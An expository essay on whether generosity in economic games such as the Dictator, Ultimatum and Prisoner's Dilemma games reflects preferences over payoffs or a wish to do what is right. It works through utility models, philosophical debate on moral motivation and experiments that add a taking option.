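# Do people in economic games prefer to do what is right, or only prefer certain payoffs?

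## The games and the two kinds of explanation

Economic games are short decision tasks with fixed rules and real money at stake. Economists and psychologists use them to study how people treat one another. In the anonymous one-shot versions, strangers interact once and never learn who the others were. Being generous cannot bring them a good reputation, a returned favour or thanks, so a person who cared only about money would have no reason to be generous. Yet many people give money away, or cooperate when they would earn more by refusing.

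Researchers make the setting this bare to rule out kindness meant to earn a favour in return, as when someone lends a neighbour a ladder in the hope of borrowing a drill. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of research, Fehr and Charness (2024) explain that one-shot anonymous experiments achieve this, but warn that they may also remove parts of social life that shape how people behave. Apart from mistakes, the generosity that remains reflects something people want for its own sake, which may be a certain division of the money or doing what they judge to be right.

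### Three games

The Dictator Game has only one decision. One person, the dictator, receives a sum of money, say $10, and chooses how much to pass to a second person, the recipient, who starts with nothing and makes no decision. If the dictator passes $3, the dictator goes home with $7 and the recipient with $3. A dictator who wanted only money would pass nothing.

Dictators pass about 20 per cent of the sum on average, according to Fehr and Charness, but few give that amount. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review of models of behaviour in such games, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report that gifts cluster at zero and at half. Hardly anyone gives more than half. The size of the two clusters varies. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) compare two early experiments. In the first, roughly 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing,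 20 per cent gave half and 60 per cent gave something in between. In the second, the shares were about 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who had all correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most. They still gave away 30.8 per cent on average, so confusion does not account for the gifts. However, the amount people give seems to depend on the protocol, so an average across protocols needs some care. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) summarised the evidence from more than a hundred experiments, and Grech et al. later sorted the same experiments by protocol. In some, half the participants are dictators. In others, everyone gives and receives at once, or everyone decides but only half the decisions take effect.

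In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both people decide at the same time. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $3. Each can keep the money (defect) or give it up so that the other person receives $6 (cooperate).

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | Ann $6, Ben $6 | Ann $0, Ben $9 |
| **Ann defects** | Ann $9, Ben $0 | Ann $3, Ben $3 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann earns $3 more by defecting, and the same holds for Ben. If both defect for that reason, they get $3 each, when they could have had $6 each by cooperating. Many people cooperate anyway, even under careful anonymity, as Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*.

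How many people cooperate depends on the payoffs. In three experiments with 1,993 participants, Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (the step from $3 to $6 in the table). People who wanted only their own earnings would defect in any Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the relative sizes of the payoffs. Mengel (2018) had earlier pooled 96 studies in *Risk and Temptation* and found that the risk of cooperating alone was the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues re-analysed those data using only the games that met the standard conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of risk was no longer significant.

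In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say $10, and the responder can veto the split. If the responder accepts an offer of $3, the proposer keeps the other $7. If the responder rejects it, both receive nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible.

Fehr and Schmidt describe a very different pattern that recurs across countries. Between 60 and 80 per cent of offers fall between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and only about 3 per cent fall below a fifth. Responders often reject low offers, and the pattern persisted in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months of participants' income. Proposers are generous partly because a low offer may be rejected, though Capraro and colleagues point to studies in which proposers offered more than they thought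 necessary. The rejections are harder to square with self-interest, because a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up money to deprive a stranger of $8.

### Explanations in terms of outcomes

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The person chooses the option with the highest number. In the traditional model, the number depends only on the person's own money. With an outcome-based social preference, it also depends on other people's money. Capraro and colleagues define these preferences as ones in which utility depends only on who takes part and how much each of them receives.

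Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. For two people, let x be a person's own payoff and y the other person's. Then

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

U is the person's utility. The term max(y − x, 0) is the gap between the two payoffs when the other person is ahead, and zero otherwise. The term max(x − y, 0) is the gap when the person is ahead, and zero otherwise. The person loses α units of utility for each dollar they are behind and β for each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β lies between 0 and 1. A negative β would mean that someone enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist but leave them out for simplicity. Someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead. With more than two players,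 the person compares their payoff with each other player's, and the formula averages the gaps.

For example, in a $10 Dictator Game, a dictator who gives at most half never has less than the recipient, so α has no effect.

| Dictator's choice | Utility if β = 0.6 | Utility if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep $10, give $0 | 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4.0 | 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Keep $8, give $2 | 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 | 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2 |
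| Keep $5, give $5 | 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 5.0 | 5 − 0.3 × 0 = 5.0 |

The first dictator splits the money equally and the second keeps it all. Giving away a dollar costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap by $2, which is worth 2β, so the threshold is β = 0.5. A dictator with a β above 0.5 gives half, one with a β below 0.5 gives nothing, and one with a β of exactly 0.5 is indifferent. The formula therefore explains the two clusters but not the many people who give $1 or $2. Fehr and Schmidt say that the data refute this prediction, and they propose letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap. If the penalty were one twenty-fourth of the squared gap, for example, keeping $8 would give a utility of 8 − 36/24 = 6.5, which is higher than the utility of keeping everything (about 5.8) or splitting equally (5).

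The model does better with the other games. A responder in the Ultimatum Game who accepts $2 out of $10 has a utility of 2 − 6α, while rejecting the offer leaves both players with nothing, which has a utility of zero. Anyone with α above one third therefore rejects. The same preferences also explain why a market can produce very unequal splits. In an experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to make an offer to a single responder, and within about six rounds the responder was taking the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens even if every player strongly dislikes inequality. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each does best to outbid the rest. One short formula thus accounts for equal splits in one setting and very unequal ones in another.

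Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), questioned whether inequality was what people minded. Their formula is a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) · x + w · y, where w = ρ · r + σ · s + θ · q

Here w is the weight a person puts on the other player's payoff. The variable r is 1 when the person is ahead and 0 otherwise, so ρ is the weight on someone who has less. The variable s is 1 when the person is behind and 0 otherwise, so σ is the weight on someone who has more. The variable q is −1 when the other player has behaved badly and 0 otherwise, so a positive θ lowers the weight on a player who has misbehaved. The θ term makes utility depend on conduct as well as money. If θ is zero, utility depends only on outcomes.

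Without its θ term, this formula includes the Fehr-Schmidt formula for two people as a special case, with ρ = β and σ = −α. A dictator with ρ = 0.6 gets the utilities in the middle column of the table above. The disagreement is about people who are behind. Under inequality aversion, σ is negative, so they would like the richer person to have less. Charness and Rabin proposed "social-welfare preferences", in which neither weight is negative and ρ is at least as large as σ. People with such preferences want everyone to have more, and care most about whoever has least.

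One of their experimental choices distinguishes inequality aversion from social-welfare preferences. A participant chose either 400 units of money for each person or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. An inequality-averse person would never take the second option, because it costs her 25 units and puts her behind. A person with social-welfare preferences takes it if σ exceeds one fifteenth. In both Barcelona and Berkeley, about half the participants took it.

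Across seven two-person dictator games, Charness and Rabin found that social-welfare preferences were consistent with 224 of 232 choices, or 97 per cent. Inequality aversion was consistent with 75 per cent, self-interest with 68 per cent and a competitive wish to be ahead with 60 per cent. But a choice counts as consistent if some permitted values of ρ and σ would produce it, and in many of the games social-welfare preferences permit both options. Charness and Rabin therefore also counted only the choices where a model allows just one option. Social-welfare preferences still had a clear lead, correctly predicting 54 of 62 choices, or 87 per cent, against 64 per cent for self-interest and 46 per cent for inequality aversion. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of games affects such scores.

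Charness and Rabin also concede that social-welfare preferences cannot explain rejections in the Ultimatum Game, which leave both people poorer. Their data conflict with the Fehr-Schmidt account of these rejections too. When 36 participants chose between 200 for themselves with 800 for the other person, and nothing for either, none chose nothing, although the values of α that Fehr and Schmidt infer from ultimatum experiments imply that 70 per cent would. A natural reading is that responders reject a stingy offer because somebody chose to make it. Charness and Rabin consider the evidence for this reading limited, since few of their participants chose nothing even after the other player had made a selfish move.

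Later work has given more support to inequality aversion. Fehr and Charness cite a meta-analysis of 41 articles in which the average weight in dictator experiments was 0.387 when ahead and −0.266 when behind, the signs that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Earlier researchers may have found less support because they relied on student samples. In experiments designed to sort people into types, 7 to 12 per cent of students were inequality averse, compared with 23 to 68 per cent of participants in broad population samples. The best outcome-based formula may therefore differ between populations. As a family, outcome-based models account at least qualitatively for dictators' gifts, cooperation and rejected offers. Capraro and colleagues accept this, although they think the family is inadequate.

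### The explanation in terms of right and wrong

The rival explanation is the moral preference hypothesis, which Capraro and Perc (2021) set out in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*. It holds that people want to do what they themselves think is right, beyond the monetary consequences. A dictator who hands over $5 may do so because she believes that someone in her position ought to share equally. She might keep the same money in circumstances where she thought that was acceptable. People can also care about money under this hypothesis, and its formal versions include both the payoffs and the wish to do right in a person's utility. Capraro and Perc apply the hypothesis to giving, cooperation, honesty and the rejection of unfair offers, and also to the Trade-Off Game, in which one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total.

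"What is right" could refer to several standards, which researchers distinguish with three terms. A personal norm is what a person thinks is right to do in a situation. An injunctive norm is what the person believes others approve or disapprove of. A descriptive norm is what the person believes others do. The three can differ for the same person. For example, a dictator might think that half is the right gift, suppose that other people would be satisfied with $3, and expect most dictators to give nothing. Capraro and Perc hold that personal norms are the main influence on behavior when nobody is watching. Other researchers have explained dictators' choices by injunctive norms, so separate evidence is needed to determine which norms matter.

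### A test that does not depend on the formula

An equal split in the Dictator Game fits both explanations, because the dictator may give $5 out of dislike for unequal payoffs or out of a belief that sharing is right. More data on how much people give will not settle the question, but experimenters can directly test a consequence of the outcome-based view.

Suppose that utility depends only on payoffs, and that an experimenter presents a game in two versions. Both have the same roles, the same options and the same money for everyone under each option, but something else differs, such as the name of an option. Each option leads to the same payoffs x and y in both versions, so its utility, U(x, y), is also the same. The options therefore rank the same way, and a person who takes the best option must take the same one in both versions. People differ in their α and β, but if the experimenter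 assigns them to the two versions at random, each group should contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences, and so make the same choices in the same proportions.

An experimenter can run this test without estimating α, β, ρ or σ. A reliable difference between the groups counts against every utility function that depends only on payoffs, including any not yet proposed. The same applies if people don't maximise utility. Capraro and colleagues consider people who try to minimise regret or guard against the worst case, and these rules fail in the same way if they depend only on payoffs.

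One exception is a dictator with β of exactly 0.5, who is indifferent between giving nothing and giving half, so something trivial might decide her choice. People also make mistakes. Charness and Rabin allow for this in their statistical work by assuming that people make an error less often the more they would lose by it, and under that assumption equal payoffs still imply equal proportions. But the argument requires the two versions to be equally easy to understand, because a confusing description could cause more errors in one group.

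Fehr and Schmidt accept that social context affects whom people compare themselves with and what they regard as the fair starting point. A defender of inequality aversion could therefore reply that a new description of the game might change people's choices by changing that comparison. If so, people may still dislike inequality, but payoffs alone don't determine their choices.

A failed test shows that something besides the payoffs matters, but it doesn't establish that people have moral preferences either. Participants could be acting on a judgement of right and wrong, or they could be working out what the experimenter wants or considers proper and doing that, which is called a demand effect.

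### Where beliefs get in the way

The test is clearest when one person's choice determines everyone's payoff. In the Dictator Game the recipient does nothing, so a dictator who gives $2 knows that she will keep $8 and doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. Capraro and colleagues observe that beliefs can still affect choices in such a game, because a person may care what a real or imagined onlooker would think of her. But that concern isn't about anyone's payoff, so if a new description changes choices because of it, the purely outcome-based account still fails.

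The Prisoner's Dilemma is different, because Ann's payoff depends on what Ben does and she has to guess. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table above and she has Fehr-Schmidt preferences with α and β both equal to 0.6. If Ben cooperates, her utility is 6 from cooperating and 9 − 0.6 × 9 = 3.6 from defecting. If Ben defects, her utility is 0 − 0.6 × 9 = −5.4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. She therefore wants to do whatever Ben does. Weighing the two cases by their probabilities, she cooperates only if she thinks Ben's chance of cooperating is above seven ninths, or about 78 per cent.

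If a friendlier name for the game raises Ann's estimate of that chance from 70 to 85 per cent, she switches from defecting to cooperating, even though she cares only about payoffs and the table has not changed. Cooperation also depends on the other player in Fehr and Schmidt's own analysis, where mutual cooperation is stable only if both players dislike being ahead strongly enough. If only one does, both defect. There is evidence that beliefs about the other player matter in practice. In the experiments of *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), a larger reward for defecting against a cooperator deterred cooperation directly and also lowered people's belief that the other player would cooperate.

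A difference in behavior between two versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma counts against outcome-based preferences only if players expected the same of each other in both. Experimenters can ask players what they expect the other to do, or use games with a single decision. The Ultimatum Game falls between the Prisoner's Dilemma and single-decision games. The proposer has to guess which offers the responder will accept. The responder knows what each answer will pay, though she may still wonder what the proposer meant by the offer.

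## How a preference for doing right is defined and modelled

"Wanting to do what is right" can mean two things. Suppose Carla has $10 to divide in a dictator game, gives the recipient half, and believes this is right. She may want to do whatever is right and have concluded that this means sharing equally. Or she may care about equality itself, and would share even if she had never considered whether it was right. These two motives can lead to different choices if her view of what is right changes.

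### Doing right as such, or caring about fairness

Philosophers call the wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, *de dicto* ("about what is said") moral motivation. A direct concern for the things that make actions right, such as fairness, honesty or somebody's welfare, is *de re* ("about the thing") motivation. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, explains the difference with a sentence from James Dreier, "Kalista desires to do what is right". Read de re, it means that for each action that is in fact right, Kalista wants to do it. Read de dicto, it means that she has one standing desire, to do whatever is right. She could have that desire even if she didn't know which action was right or was badly mistaken about it.

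Michael Smith made the distinction prominent in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He imagines a voter who supports a libertarian party until an argument changes his most fundamental values. The voter then judges that he should vote for the social democrats and becomes motivated to do so. Smith thinks the motivation of good and strong-willed people reliably follows their judgement in this way, and that a theory of moral motivation has to explain why.

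*Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer, 1997) describes a dilemma that Smith poses for externalists, who hold that a moral judgement doesn't motivate anyone by itself and that the motivation must come from a separate desire. In Smith's example, a voter changes his mind about which party it is right to vote for. His earlier de re desire was to vote libertarian, so it cannot explain why he now wants to vote for the social democrats. A standing desire to do whatever is right would explain it. But Smith argues that if all the voter's moral concerns derived from that desire, he would have "a fetish or moral vice", because good people care directly about their friends, honesty and justice. Smith borrows Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man has to reflect that morality permits him to favour his wife, he has "one thought too many".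 Smith concludes that a moral judgement does motivate by itself, at least in people who are practically rational, a view called internalism.

Lillehammer replies with cases in which the de dicto desire to do right reflects well on a good person. A woman who has temporarily lost her affection for her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at that moment she doesn't care about them. Her general wish to do right stops her when her direct concern for him would not. In another case, a father reports his son for murder, knowing his son will be executed. It would be odd to demand that a good father directly desire to send his son to his death.

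Carbonell argues that people can be moved by love and by a wish to do right at the same time. The husband in Williams's example thinks both of his wife and of what morality permits, so the example does not show that a wish to do right drives out love. If he could reach her only by steering his boat through twenty swimming children, he ought to stop and think about what is permissible. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, adds that good people sometimes re-examine even their deepest moral beliefs. This is easier to explain if they want to act on the moral truth, whatever it turns out to be.

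Smith's charge still has defenders. *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* starts from R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as an interest in something that does not deserve it. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, describes one reason to think that rightness itself does not deserve interest. Rightness may only measure how strongly moral reasons support an action, just as tallness measures height but has no height. In that case, it is the reasons that deserve concern.

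These arguments are about whether the de dicto motive is admirable. An economist who wants to predict choices needs to know only whether people have it, and it could be common even if it is a vice.

### What happens when the right action changes

Suppose a friend convinces Carla that nobody has any duty to share a windfall with a stranger, while the sum, the recipient and the options stay the same. If she gave $5 only because she wanted to do what was right, she will now keep the whole $10. If she gave because she dislikes unequal payoffs, she will still give $5, since keeping everything would be just as unequal as before. On Smith's account, she would probably also keep the money, because her motivation would follow her new judgement directly, without a general desire to do right. Choices that follow people's judgements are therefore evidence that the judgements matter, but they don't establish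 that people have a de dicto desire to do what is right.

Economists usually change the situation rather than argue participants out of their moral beliefs, which makes the motives harder to separate. If Carla learns that the $10 is her pay for an hour's work, she may decide that keeping it is right, and keep it for that reason. But someone who cares directly about people getting what they have earned would also keep it, without thinking about whether it is right. Carla would still give half only if she cared about nothing but equality.

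A direct concern can also persist when it no longer leads to the right action. In an example Howard takes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, a fair division of disputed land may have catastrophic effects that would make it wrong. Someone who cared only about fairness would divide the land fairly anyway, while someone who wanted to do right as such would not if they saw the danger. Howard proposes a third kind of desire, for actions whose favourable features are sufficient to make them right. Someone with this desire need not think of the actions as "right", but would also abandon the fair division once its effects outweighed its fairness.

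Some de re concerns are outcome-based social preferences, such as Carla's dislike of unequal payoffs, which Fehr and Schmidt's β can represent. A direct concern for honesty is not outcome-based, because a lie and a true statement can lead to the same payoffs. So an experiment that rules out every outcome-based preference still doesn't show whether people want to do right as such or care directly about something other than payoffs, such as honesty or keeping a promise.

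### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction seventeen years before Smith's book. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, and described two departures from it, sympathy and commitment.

Sympathy occurs when another person's fortunes affect one's own welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, quotes Sen's example of someone who feels sick at knowing that other people are being tortured. Sen considers acting from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a person who takes pleasure in another's pleasure may serve her own utility by helping. When a person acts from commitment, her choice is no longer tied to her own welfare. For example, Carla acts from sympathy if she gives because the recipient's gain will cheer her up, but from commitment if she gives because she thinks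 she ought to and would do so even if it left her feeling no better.

A person who gives out of duty may enjoy having done so. Peacock therefore argues that acting from duty differs from acting from sympathy in the reason for the choice, not in the welfare the person expects from it. If so, an experimenter who finds that generous dictators feel good afterwards has not shown that they acted from sympathy.

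Sympathy and commitment also lead to different behaviour when the right action changes. After the friend's argument, a sympathetic Carla still gives, because the recipient's pleasure still pleases her. A committed Carla reconsiders. She keeps the money if she was committed to doing right as such (a de dicto commitment), but may go on sharing if she was committed to equality (a de re commitment).

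Sen thought that economists could not represent commitment with a single ranking of options. *Rational Fools* calls for a richer structure with "metarankings", which are rankings of preference rankings. For example, Carla might prefer keeping the money to sharing it, yet think it morally better to have the opposite preference. Most economists who model moral preferences have more simply put money and morality into one utility function. In such a function, a high utility means only that the person would choose the option, not that she would be better off with it.

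### Adding a moral term to the money

The main models have the same basic form. The utility of an action a is v(π(a)) plus a moral term, where π(a) is the money the action brings the person who takes it and v converts money into utility. Two actions with the same payoffs for everyone can differ in utility because the moral term depends on the action itself. The models differ in what determines that term.

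Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg published a precursor in 2003. In their model, as Capraro and colleagues describe it, people divide their time between leisure and work for a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed. Each person has in mind a morally ideal effort, the one that would maximise everyone's total utility, and loses utility as their actual effort moves away from it. In Brekke and colleagues' example, the loss grows with the square of the distance.

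The same idea applies to the Dictator Game, with money in place of time. Suppose Carla's ideal gift is $5 and the penalty for missing it is a quarter of the squared distance. Giving nothing has a utility of 10 − 25/4 = 3.75, and giving $5 has a utility of 5. She does best by giving $3, for a utility of 7 − 4/4 = 6. She stops short of her ideal because giving another $2 would reduce the penalty by only 1. The basic Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain in-between gifts like this one.

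Brekke and colleagues wanted to explain why money sometimes weakens the motive to contribute, as when payment reduces blood donation. In their model, a fee for not contributing can reduce a person's ideal effort to zero. This happens if the fee is high enough to buy the missing contribution elsewhere and the person values the free time more than the money. People who care as much as before about reaching their ideal can then pay the fee with a clear conscience. The model is hard to apply to games in which nobody contributes to anything, such as the Ultimatum Game and the Trade-Off Game.

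Levitt and List proposed a more general function in 2007:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + m(a)

The term m(a) is the moral cost or benefit of the action. It depends on the harm the action does to others, on society's norms and laws, and on how closely other people are watching. Levitt and List assume that the more a person gains, the more others lose. Capraro and colleagues point out that this is false when a responder rejects a low offer, because both players then lose money. They consider this a minor limitation that could be removed by using a slightly more general function that treats other people's payoffs separately.

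Krupka and Weber, in 2013, tied the moral term to the injunctive norm:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + γ · N(a)

N(a) is how appropriate society considers the action, and it is negative for inappropriate actions. The weight γ is how much a person cares about this appropriateness. N is the same for everyone, so in the model, if two people value money equally but choose differently in the same game, they must differ in γ. Krupka and Weber measured N by paying participants to guess how others would rate each action.

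Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's function of 2020 looks almost the same:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + φ · η(a)

Here φ is again the weight a person puts on the norm, but η, the appropriateness of an outcome, is calculated instead of taken from ratings. For each outcome, the researchers add up the players' dissatisfaction, which is the difference between what they get and what they could have got in other outcomes. An outcome with less total dissatisfaction is more appropriate.

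Take a Prisoner's Dilemma between Ann and Ben. If both cooperate, each gets $6 but could have had $9 in another outcome, so each has a dissatisfaction of 3, for a total of 6. If both defect, each gets $3 but could have had $6 or $9, so each has a dissatisfaction of 3 + 6 = 9, for a total of 18. If only Ann cooperates, she gets nothing but could have had $3, $6 or $9, so her dissatisfaction is 18, while Ben has none. Mutual cooperation has the lowest total and is therefore the most appropriate outcome, a result that follows from the payoffs without asking anyone's opinion.

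One limitation of this calculation is that an outcome that is better for every player than another always leaves less dissatisfaction, and so always counts as more appropriate. Capraro and Perc object that some people tell the truth even when a lie would earn more for everybody. Another limitation is that η depends only on the payoffs in the game, so it cannot change when an experimenter only rewords the options, though it can change when the experimenter adds an option, because players then have something else they could have had.

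Capraro and Perc's own function replaces society's view with the individual's:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μ · P(a)

P(a) is the person's personal norm, the extent to which they think the action is morally right. The weight μ is how much they care about doing what they think is right. Capraro and colleagues illustrate the difference from Krupka and Weber's model with a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. She may well believe that most people would find the steak more appropriate. In that case, the price and the injunctive norm both favour the steak, and only her personal norm explains why she pays double for the vegan meal.

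Personal and social norms could both matter in principle. Bašić and Verrina's 2021 utility function has a separately weighted term for each, so researchers can estimate from the data how much each contributes. Alger and Weibull instead use universalisation, in which a player values an action partly by the payoff it would bring them if the other player took it too.

| Moral term | What determines it | Can it differ between members of one society? | Can new wording alone change it? |
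|---|---|---|---|
| Moral cost, m(a) | Harm to others, norms and laws, scrutiny | Yes | Yes, by changing which norm seems to apply |
| Social appropriateness, N(a) | What society approves of | No | Yes |
| Dissatisfaction, η(a) | The payoffs of all players in all outcomes | No | No |
| Personal norm, P(a) | What the person thinks is right | Yes | Yes |

P is the closest of these terms to de dicto motivation, because it refers to rightness and not to any particular feature of an action. But the formula doesn't specify how a judgement affects a choice. It would fit equally well if people came to care directly about whatever they judged to be right, as in Smith's account.

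### A reversal with the same weight on morality

To illustrate Capraro and Perc's model, suppose that Carla can either keep her $10 or give $5 of it away. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her, and she rates the rightness of each option from 0 (completely wrong) to 1 (completely right). μ is 8, so moving from a completely wrong action to a completely right one is worth $8 to her. At first, she rates sharing at 0.9 and keeping everything at 0.1. A change in context then raises her rating of keeping everything to 0.5.

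| Option | Utility when keeping has a rating of 0.1 | Utility when keeping has a rating of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep $10 | 10 + 8 × 0.1 = 10.8 | 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 14.0 |
| Give $5 | 5 + 8 × 0.9 = 12.2 | 5 + 8 × 0.9 = 12.2 |

Carla gives in the original context and keeps in the new one, even though the payoffs and her concern for doing right are the same in both.

The model also implies that not everyone will switch. Giving costs $5. In the original context it gains 0.8 on the rating scale, so a person gives if 0.8μ is more than 5, or μ is above 6.25. In the new context it gains only 0.4, so μ must be above 12.5. People with a μ below 6.25 keep the money both times, and people with a μ above 12.5 give both times. Those in between give in the original context and keep the money in the new one, so the size of the effect depends on how many people are in that range.

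### The objection that the theory can fit anything

Economists can choose the moral term freely, which is also the main objection to it. If someone gives, an economist can suppose that they thought giving was right. If they keep the money after a change in the instructions, the economist can suppose that the change made keeping seem more acceptable. If they had given more instead, the economist could have supposed that the change made keeping seem less acceptable. Some P makes any given choice the best one, so choosing P to fit what someone did doesn't explain much.

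Some of the literature is open to this complaint. Capraro and colleagues observe that Akerlof and Kranton's model, in which utility depends on a person's identity, fits all the main experimental findings if one assumes that identity includes a tendency to follow norms. They also note that general models of framing effects can explain the findings "by choosing suitable frames and utility functions". In a large experiment, Chapman et al. found that eight standard measures of concern for others fell into three nearly unrelated groups. Capraro and colleagues argue that this contradicts outcome-based models but not moral ones, since people may differ in which moral considerations they weigh most. That is true, but the result gives little support to a theory that would allow any pattern of correlations.

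Choices alone cannot even separate μ from P. Carla would also have switched to keeping the money if her ratings had stayed at 0.1 and 0.9 and μ had fallen from 8 to 4, because keeping would then have a utility of 10.4 and giving 8.6. In that case she would care less about morality, while her view of what it required stayed the same.

Researchers must measure P separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. Capraro and Perc propose asking people how right they personally think each action is, and using the ratings in a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor predicts the choices. The coefficient on the ratings estimates the average μ. If the regression also includes the payoffs, their coefficient estimates the average weight on money.

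Once the ratings are fixed, the theory can fail. The coefficient may be zero, or a new context may change only people's choices or only their ratings. Suppose researchers had estimated Carla's μ as 8 in the original context, and then measured the new rating of 0.5. The model would predict that she keeps the money. If she gave it away, a defender could save the model only by claiming that her μ had risen above 12.5. Separate ratings are therefore enough to test the model only if the defender also holds μ constant or measures it independently.

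Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured such a weight in 2016. Participants guided a stick figure across a screen past five traffic lights, each of which turned red as the figure approached and green again after five seconds. Every second of waiting cost them money, so the total time they waited was used to measure how much they cared about following rules. Waiting time predicted how much they gave in the Dictator Game and contributed to a public good, and it was correlated with the lowest offer they would accept in the Ultimatum Game. This is evidence against the charge that the weight is arbitrary, since nobody else gains or loses when a participant waits at a light. However, the experimenter set the rule, so people who obeyed it may have been showing deference rather than a desire to do what they personally thought was right.

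Even with good measurements, Capraro and Perc's model cannot predict behaviour in a new situation until someone has asked people what they think is right there. Capraro and Perc would like to remove this step by estimating P from the language of the instructions, perhaps with sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model does not need this step because anyone can calculate η from the payoffs before the experiment begins. This makes their model easier to test and to refute.

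## Experiments that change the options or require a lie

Suppose Carla prefers giving $2 to giving nothing. If only payoffs matter to her, she will still prefer giving $2 when an experimenter adds a third option, because the first two pay what they paid before. She may switch to the new option if she likes it best, but she has no reason to switch to giving nothing. So in a large group of people who care only about payoffs, adding an option can't make any old choice more popular.

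Experimenters can also keep the allocations the same but require participants to lie to get one of them. Someone who cares only about who gets how much money will choose the same allocation as before.

### Giving when taking is possible

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money from the recipient. Each dictator, a student at the University of Maryland, had $10, and a recipient in another room had $5. In the baseline treatment, dictators could give up to $5 in steps of 50 cents, and 17 of 24 (71 per cent) gave something. In another treatment, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and 16 of 46 (35 per cent) gave something. About 20 per cent took the dollar, according to Capraro and colleagues, and the largest group neither gave nor took.

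Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the share of givers should have stayed near 71 per cent when taking was allowed, and nearly everyone else should have taken the dollar. A dictator with β above 0.5 gives $2.50 in both treatments, which leaves both players with $7.50. A dictator with β below 0.5 gives nothing in the baseline and takes the dollar when she can, because her utility from taking it, 11 − 7β, is then larger than her utility from doing nothing, 10 − 5β.

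The evidence against outcome-based preferences in general is weaker. The share of dictators who neither gave nor took rose from 29 to about 45 per cent. No utility function defined only on payoffs allows this, but in groups this small the rise could be chance. The fall in giving is statistically significant, but in principle some of it could come from people who prefer giving $2 to giving nothing, but prefer taking $1 to either. Those would be strange preferences, and since only a fifth of the dictators took, they could explain at most 20 percentage points of the 36-point fall.

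In a third treatment, List let dictators take up to $5. Only five of 50 gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50. A fourth treatment had the same options, but the players first earned their money, $10 for dictators and $5 for recipients, by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity's fundraising campaign. Of these 47 dictators, 31 left the money as it was, 13 took some and three gave some. Since the options hadn't changed, the reluctance to take must have come from how the players got the money. Dictators may have cared directly about what people had earned, or they may have believed that taking someone's wages is wrong.

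Bardsley had run a similar experiment before List, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley also found that the chance to take reduced giving.

List suggests two reasons why people stop giving when they could also take. The first is that the usual game puts pressure on dictators to give, since an experimenter has just handed them money and asked whether they would like to share it. If taking is also allowed, the norm changes, and dictators have the "moral authority" to give nothing. The second is that people want to avoid looking completely selfish, to others or to themselves. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish option, so a dictator has to give something to avoid that. When she can also take, she only has to leave the money alone. She could care about her image in this way without having any view about what is right.

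Dictators might also infer from the new option whose money it is. A dictator who is unsure may share equally when she can only give, but feel entitled to the whole sum when the experimenter lets her take it. *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation online with 430 dictators from Denmark's general adult population. Each dictator had 200 kroner and each recipient 100, about $50 in total. When dictators could take up to 100 kroner as well as give, the share who gave fell from 74 to 34 per cent.

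In two other treatments, each player first earned 150 kroner by counting orange cells in a grid. Because they had done the same work for the same pay, there was little doubt that they had equal claims to the money. The share of givers still fell from 71 to 36 per cent, so uncertainty about entitlement can't explain the effect. The effect also isn't limited to students, and Cappelen and colleagues found no significant difference in its size by sex, age or education. They conclude that dictators may want to signal that they are not entirely selfish, or may follow a norm that depends on the options.

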